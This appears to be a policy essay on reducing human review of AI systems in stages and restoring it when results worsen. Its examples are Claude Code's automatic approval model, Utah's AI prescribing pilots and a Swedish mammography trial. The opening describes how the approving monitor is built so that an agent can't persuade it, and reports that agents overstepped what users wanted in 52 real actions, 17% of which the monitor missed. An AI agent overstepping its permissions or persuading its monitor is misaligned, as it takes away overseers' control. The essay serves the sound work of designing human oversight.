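An organisation can also have another AI model handle routine approvals, as Claude Code's automatic mode does. The approving model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's own explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve a bad action. If the approving model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, the agent stops and a person has to step in.

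Anthropic tested this arrangement on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and found that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. On 52 real actions where an agent went beyond what the user wanted, it missed 17%. With so few examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. It could also be higher in practice, because the 52 were all actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, so the test leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

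In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Sometimes the user had approved something similar earlier. The shop could avoid this mistake by limiting each approval to one action, so that permission to email the buyers of a faulty kettle doesn't extend to the buyers of a toaster.

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. For a user who would otherwise turn off all permission requests, a model that stops 83% of these actions is a large improvement. Anthropic acknowledges that the model may be worse for someone who reads every request carefully, and says it shouldn't replace careful human review where the stakes are high. Most organisations need to know how many of the same 52 actions a tired user would have approved, but Anthropic doesn't report this.

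### Whether an agent can earn more freedom

More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI companies, government institutes and universities, drew up a consensus on AI safety after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. One of its principles is that agents should earn greater autonomy by demonstrating reliability rather than receive it by default. People should make decisions at set points that depend on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Organisations can relax approval requirements as the agent's record justifies it.

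Under this principle, trust should be based on performance data, which is a better basis than familiarity. Claude Code users may switch to automatic approval because the agent has worked well for them, because they are tired of approving each action, or because they have just discovered the setting.

The main objection is that a good record on common, easy tasks is weak evidence of how an agent will handle rare ones. If the shop's employees check 500 of the assistant's proposed refunds and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the overall error rate is below about 0.6%. But if only five of the 500 involved an unusual case, such as a customer disputing a payment made by a relative who has died, the error rate for such cases could still be as high as 45%. The shop would learn more about these cases by giving the assistant 100 invented ones in a test system.

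An agent that is reliable in one field may not be reliable in another. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to check because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's output may take as much expertise as producing it. An agent working there can build a good record partly because nobody has found its mistakes.

The shop should therefore keep a separate record for each action and each important type of case. It should count the assistant's proposals as they were before an employee corrected them, since the final results also reflect the employee's work.

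Some actions are so rare that their record will never be long enough to justify ending approval. If the shop sends 12 mass emails a year and makes no errors in the first year, the error rate could still be as high as 22%. Approving one email a month takes almost no effort, so the shop has little reason to stop.

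## Reduce review in stages and restore it when results worsen

A calculation that favours lighter review rests on estimates. An organisation that cuts review all at once may discover that an estimate was wrong only after the system's errors have hurt people. A safer method has four stages. The organisation first compares the system with current practice, then has people approve every output before it takes effect, then has them review every output afterwards, and finally has them check only a random sample.

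### Compare the system with current practice

The comparison can start with past cases, where the system's mistakes affect nobody. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* simulated this on 275,900 past breast screening cases, with AI replacing one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram. This would have cut the radiologists' work by 30% to 45% with no meaningful loss in cancer detection. But the two readers would have disagreed more often, raising the share of cases that needed a further opinion from 3.3% to 12.3%, which a programme can plan for if it knows in advance.

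The cases used to justify lighter review have to resemble the new work. Before the US company Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions in Utah, a study compared its AI with doctors in 500 online urgent-care visits. The treatment plans aligned in 99.2% of cases, according to Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). But treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood thinner for another 90 days, so the result is weak evidence about renewals.

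Doctors also make mistakes when they renew prescriptions. According to Doctronic's proposal, they often renew them without any contact with the patient. If busy clinics get 1% of renewals wrong, an AI that gets 0.5% wrong makes patients safer. Utah's published results compare the AI with the physicians who review its work, which doesn't show how often ordinary clinics make mistakes. Measuring that would require independent doctors to judge a random sample of ordinary renewals by the same standard applied to the AI.

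### Utah's prescribing pilots

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax particular rules for a company for a limited period, but only if the agency that regulates the industry also signs the agreement, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Three of these agreements let AI prescribe drugs. Doctronic's pilot began in January 2026. The Utah Department of Commerce describes Legion's pilot for psychiatric drugs. Nolla Health's acne pilot began in October, and *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports its three stages of physician review.

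| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI prescribes | Renewals of about 190 common drugs | Renewals of psychiatric drugs, such as antidepressants | New prescriptions for topical acne treatments |
| A physician approves every decision first | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| A physician reviews every decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to the 500th patient |
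| A physician checks a sample | 5–10% each month | A random sample each month | A sample each week |

Only Doctronic's pilot has published results so far. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest, such as a lab result. A second physician reviewed those and usually approved the renewal, so at least one physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The physicians thought the AI had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to a physician.

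After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found some weaknesses. The state has since removed one drug from the list and begun an independent evaluation, according to *Healthcare AI*, the state's slides for the medical licensing board.

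#### What an agreement rate can hide

The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor because a renewal counts as a mistake only if two physicians object. Suppose each physician independently has a 60% chance of noticing an unsafe renewal. Both will notice only 36% of the time, so the other 64% of unsafe renewals will count as appropriate.

The physicians also judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI didn't ask about a recent hospital stay, they might not learn of it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discussed whether the pilot should require access to patients' existing health records, and the slides list improved requirements for such records among the changes.

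Physicians must agree with Legion's AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements and then at most nine. Doctronic's 91% and 97% both fall short of these thresholds. That doesn't prove Doctronic's system is worse, because it handles a much wider range of drugs. According to the state's slides, reviewers agreed with Doctronic's system as often as they agreed with each other.

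This makes a 98% pass mark harder to interpret. If two careful physicians would disagree about 9% of renewals, a system is unlikely to reach 98% agreement with its reviewers unless they defer to it. The pass mark should therefore be paired with a separate test of the reviewers, such as the planted errors described earlier.

An agreement rate also gives a missing blood test the same weight as a dangerous drug interaction, so serious errors need their own limit.

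### What a run without serious errors proves

Suppose there are no serious errors among Nolla's first 100 patients. If the cases are independent and the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^100, which is about 5% when p is 3%. So at 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 patients without a serious error, this upper limit falls to about 0.6%.

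If reviewers find no errors in n cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. This assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only a fraction d of errors, the limit rises to about 3 ÷ (n × d).

| Cases with no serious error found | Limit if reviewers catch every error | Limit if they catch 60% | Limit if they catch 10% |
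|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.9% | 30% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.4% | 2.4% |

For topical acne treatments, these numbers may be good enough to start reducing review. Most mistakes would irritate the skin or waste a few weeks, and the patient can stop using the product. After the 100th patient, a physician still reviews every decision and can contact anyone who got the wrong treatment.

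The move to a weekly sample after 500 patients is harder to defend on these numbers alone. An AI could mistake another skin disease for acne, or recommend a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy, such as tazarotene, to a pregnant patient. If 20,000 people used the service in a year, a serious error rate of 0.6% would mean 120 such mistakes, and the sample would miss most of them. The real rate may be far lower, but 500 patients are too few to show that. Nolla could reduce the risk by leaving the most dangerous drugs off its list or by having a physician approve every prescription for them.

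Doctronic's first two phases cover 1,250 patients. With 192 drugs on its list, that averages six or seven patients per drug. Some of the drugs are much riskier than others, including the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. If 25 of the patients took blood thinners and none had a serious error, the serious error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 11%. The American College of Physicians (2026) objected to renewals without a physician's review at the time and argued that renewals are more complex than they look. That argument is strongest for the riskier drugs. The state could count renewals of those drugs separately and keep prior approval for them until they have a long enough record.

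A company could also get a clean run by trying repeatedly. A system that makes serious errors in 3% of cases has a 5% chance of getting through 100 cases without one. But if the company starts again with a new batch after each failure, it has a 39% chance of getting at least one clean batch in ten. Failed attempts therefore have to count towards the result, unless the company has fixed the fault that caused them.

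#### Work backwards from the error rate

An organisation can use the same rule to decide how long a stage should last. Under the earlier calculation, having a caseworker check the welfare agency's stopped payments was worthwhile unless the system got fewer than about 0.5% wrong. If caseworkers catch 60% of errors, the agency must check 1,000 stopped payments in a row without finding an error, from 3 ÷ (0.005 × 0.6), before it can conclude that the error rate is below 0.5%. The system in the earlier example gets 2% wrong, so caseworkers would find about 12 errors in 1,000 stopped payments and the agency would have to keep full review.

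A rule that allows no errors will also fail many good systems. If the agency improved its income matching until only 0.1% of stops were wrong, the system would still fail this test 45% of the time. Allowing up to two errors in 2,100 stops gives the same assurance, and the improved system would pass 87% of the time. At about 40 stops per working day, the longer test would take ten or eleven weeks.

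### Write the conditions for both directions

Doctronic's contract lists what the company must measure in each phase, including how often physicians agree with the AI and how often pharmacists send a renewal back to a physician. It doesn't set pass marks for these measures or a rule for returning to an earlier phase. If the company fails to meet its obligations, the state can demand a plan to fix the problem and void the agreement if the plan isn't good enough. The state can also end the agreement at any time.

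These are strong powers, but officials may hesitate to cancel a whole pilot because results are slightly worse. Returning to the previous phase is a smaller step, so they are more likely to take it early. The welfare agency might write a plan like this one for its improved system:

| Stage | Move on if | Go back if |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers approve every stop before it takes effect | They find at most two errors in 2,100 stops | A fault affects many cases, in which event the agency switches the system off |
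| Caseworkers review every stop within two days of its taking effect | They find at most two errors in another 2,100 stops | They find a third error, or a single error that did serious harm |
| Caseworkers check 50 random stops a week | This stage continues | They find two errors in one week |

At an error rate of 0.5%, two errors would turn up in the same weekly sample by chance only about once in two years. The plan works only if caseworkers keep catching at least 60% of planted errors.

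The agency should require less evidence to restore review than to reduce it further. Restoring it unnecessarily wastes $12 a case, whereas a wrong stop that nobody prevents does about $4,100 of lasting harm.

Everyone involved also needs to follow the same plan. In Doctronic's second phase, the contract has physicians review all renewals for the next 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases. If reviewers found no serious errors in a sample of 100, the true rate could still be 3%, compared with 0.3% if they found none in all 1,000.

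#### When the system changes

A record of good results applies only to the version of the system that produced it. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians found it overcautious. That could help patients who now wait for a physician unnecessarily. But some of the present caution may prevent serious errors, so if the company makes the change, it should return to full review for the kinds of cases affected. Utah seems to appreciate the danger. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's AI office as saying "we aren't rushing" to reduce overcaution.

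TechTarget also reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar, warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it first received. Doctronic hopes to add more drugs, possibly including injectable ones, once it has shown that the system is safe. The system's record with blood pressure tablets provides little evidence of how safely it would handle injections, so each new group of drugs should begin with prior approval.

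### What a randomised trial adds

The Swedish MASAI trial tested lighter review of mammograms much more rigorously than a staged release can. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden's screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to a process in which AI first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist then read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

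The workload and detection figures below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the numbers of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening.

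| | AI-guided reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI-guided reading, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, with almost the same rate of false alarms. Interval cancers were the main outcome because they include cancers that the radiologists missed. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-guided reading if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in the interval cancer rate. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, which met that criterion.

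AusDoc's headline that AI "cuts interval cancers by 12%" overstates the result, since a difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance. The 76 extra cancers found at screening also don't all represent lives saved. If all of them would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, the number of interval cancers should have fallen by much more than 11. Double reading might have found some of the rest at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm.

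#### What the trial can show that Utah's pilots can't

In Utah, an error counts only if a reviewer notices it or someone reports harm. In MASAI, many of the cancers that the radiologists and the AI both missed were found later, and the researchers counted them in both groups. This let them measure the effect on patients without assuming the reviewers were right.

Random assignment also shows what would have happened under the old method. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in a German programme with 463,094 women, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. But the radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed. Before-and-after comparisons have a similar weakness, because the patients, staff or equipment may change along with the review.

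The disadvantages of a trial like MASAI are its size and length. Its final results came almost five years after the first woman joined, and they apply to one version of one product. The trial also changed both the number of readers and the marks on the images, so it can't show the effect of either change alone. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram. In ScreenTrustCAD, a trial covered by *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI alone detected about as many cancers as two radiologists, but radiologists also read all of those mammograms.

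A trial can be combined with a staged release. Sánchez describes MASAI's interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, which showed that detection hadn't fallen. Utah could assign renewal requests at random to the AI or to an ordinary clinic, then compare hospital admissions and missed doses over the following months. This trial would need far more patients than the pilots' early phases include. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious harm from 0.5% to 1% would require about 4,700 people in each group.

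### Keep checking a random sample

Even a system that passed a large trial can develop a fault later, for example after a software update. Suppose the online shop's assistant settles 1,100 complaints a day and employees check 50 of them at random. If a fault affects 5% of cases, the daily sample has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of including at least one. If the employees catch only 60% of errors, their chance of finding at least one falls to 78% (1 − 0.97^50) on the first day but reaches 95% within two days.

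The number of cases checked matters more than the percentage. Doctronic's contract requires a monthly review of 5–10% of renewals in the third phase. If the AI handles 200 renewals a month, a 5% sample is only ten cases, and the chance that it includes one affected by a fault that occurs in one renewal in 20 is about 40%. If the AI handles 20,000, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly include some affected cases. But a fault that started just after the last check could by then have affected 1,000 patients. Checking a quarter as many cases every week would take about the same work and find the fault sooner.

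Finding one error doesn't necessarily mean something has changed. The shop's assistant normally gets 2% of cases wrong, so 64% of daily samples will contain at least one error even when nothing has changed. The shop needs a higher threshold, such as four errors in a day. If employees notice every error, this threshold will cause a false alarm about once every eight weeks. A fault that raises the error rate from 2% to 7% will set off the alarm on 47% of days, and has a 96% chance of doing so within five days.

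The sample should also include cases where the system took no action. Canada's benefit officers check claims that the model marked "no change". Doctronic's physicians could likewise check renewals that the AI refused, because going without a heart drug may harm a patient as much as getting the wrong one.

### Other signs that review should return

A random sample of 50 may miss everyone in a small group affected by a new fault, so the organisation should also watch for other changes.

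- **More appeals, or more successful ones.** Either can mean that the system has become less accurate. But a fall in appeals isn't reassuring, as Michigan's experience shows.
- **Changed inputs.** An employer may switch payroll software and begin reporting income by the month instead of the fortnight. Staff can track how many records are blank, zero or far outside the usual range, which might have revealed the fault in Allegheny County's child-welfare tool sooner.
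- **Rising volume.** A surge often brings different cases as well as more of them. When recalculation tasks for Canada's Employment Insurance surged in the pandemic, many claimants may have had work histories unlike those in earlier years.
- **New uses.** If the welfare agency starts using its income-matching system for housing benefit, the old audit results don't cover the new decisions.
- **Shorter review times.** If caseworkers' average time per file drops from ten minutes to three, they may have become more efficient, or they may have stopped opening the payslips.

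People outside the organisation may notice problems first. Pharmacists can see which of Doctronic's renewals come from AI and can refer any of them to a physician, so a sudden increase in referrals for one drug would be a good reason to restore prior approval for that drug. Legion's pilot also includes audits triggered by reported incidents, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

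How much review to restore should depend on what has changed. A new use or a major change to the inputs justifies full review straight away, because the earlier evidence no longer applies. A modest rise in appeals might first lead to a larger audit sample.

### Who can restore review

The person who sees the audit results should be able to restore full review the same day. If she first has to persuade the manager whose budget depends on lighter review, the delay could affect hundreds more people. The organisation can restore full review automatically when results cross a written limit, so that a senior manager has to justify continuing lighter review rather than ending it.

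Utah's medical licensing board could object to the Doctronic pilot but couldn't suspend it, because the board has only an advisory role. It learned about the agreement only after it was in place. In April 2026, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, pointing out that a physician was still approving every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). This was a reasonable answer for the first phase if the physicians were checking properly, but it won't apply once the AI can send renewals to pharmacies without prior approval. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board.

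The company being tested may also have a say. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers Nolla, requires the company's signature on any amendment to the safety protocol. The conditions for restoring review are much easier to agree on at the start than during a dispute about whether the AI has harmed someone. The contract does allow state-vetted auditors to check Nolla's data, so the state needn't rely only on the company's account.

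#### Keep enough reviewers

An organization can restore full review only if it still has enough people trained to do it. In the MASAI trial, AI-guided reading of mammograms required 56% as many readings as double reading. If a hospital cut its radiologists' hours to match and then had to withdraw the AI, it could double-read only 56% of its mammograms. Breast radiologists are already scarce and take years to train. Those who remained might also be out of practice at working without AI.

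The hospital could avoid this by giving radiologists other work, such as examining women called back after screening, and having them regularly read some mammograms without AI. This saves less money than cutting their posts, so the hospital should subtract the cost of keeping them available from the savings it expects from lighter review.

When an organisation has too few reviewers, it can slow the system down. Suppose the welfare agency needs two caseworkers to review 40 proposed stops a day, but has kept only one, who can review 25. It can keep paying the other 15 households until someone has read their files. The delay costs the agency some money, but it prevents unchecked errors from cutting off anyone's income.

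Slowing down is much riskier for prescriptions. If Utah had to suspend AI renewals, patients might run out of drugs while waiting for an appointment, especially in rural counties with few doctors. Before reducing review to a small sample, Doctronic should therefore show that its physicians could take over a typical week's renewals at short notice.
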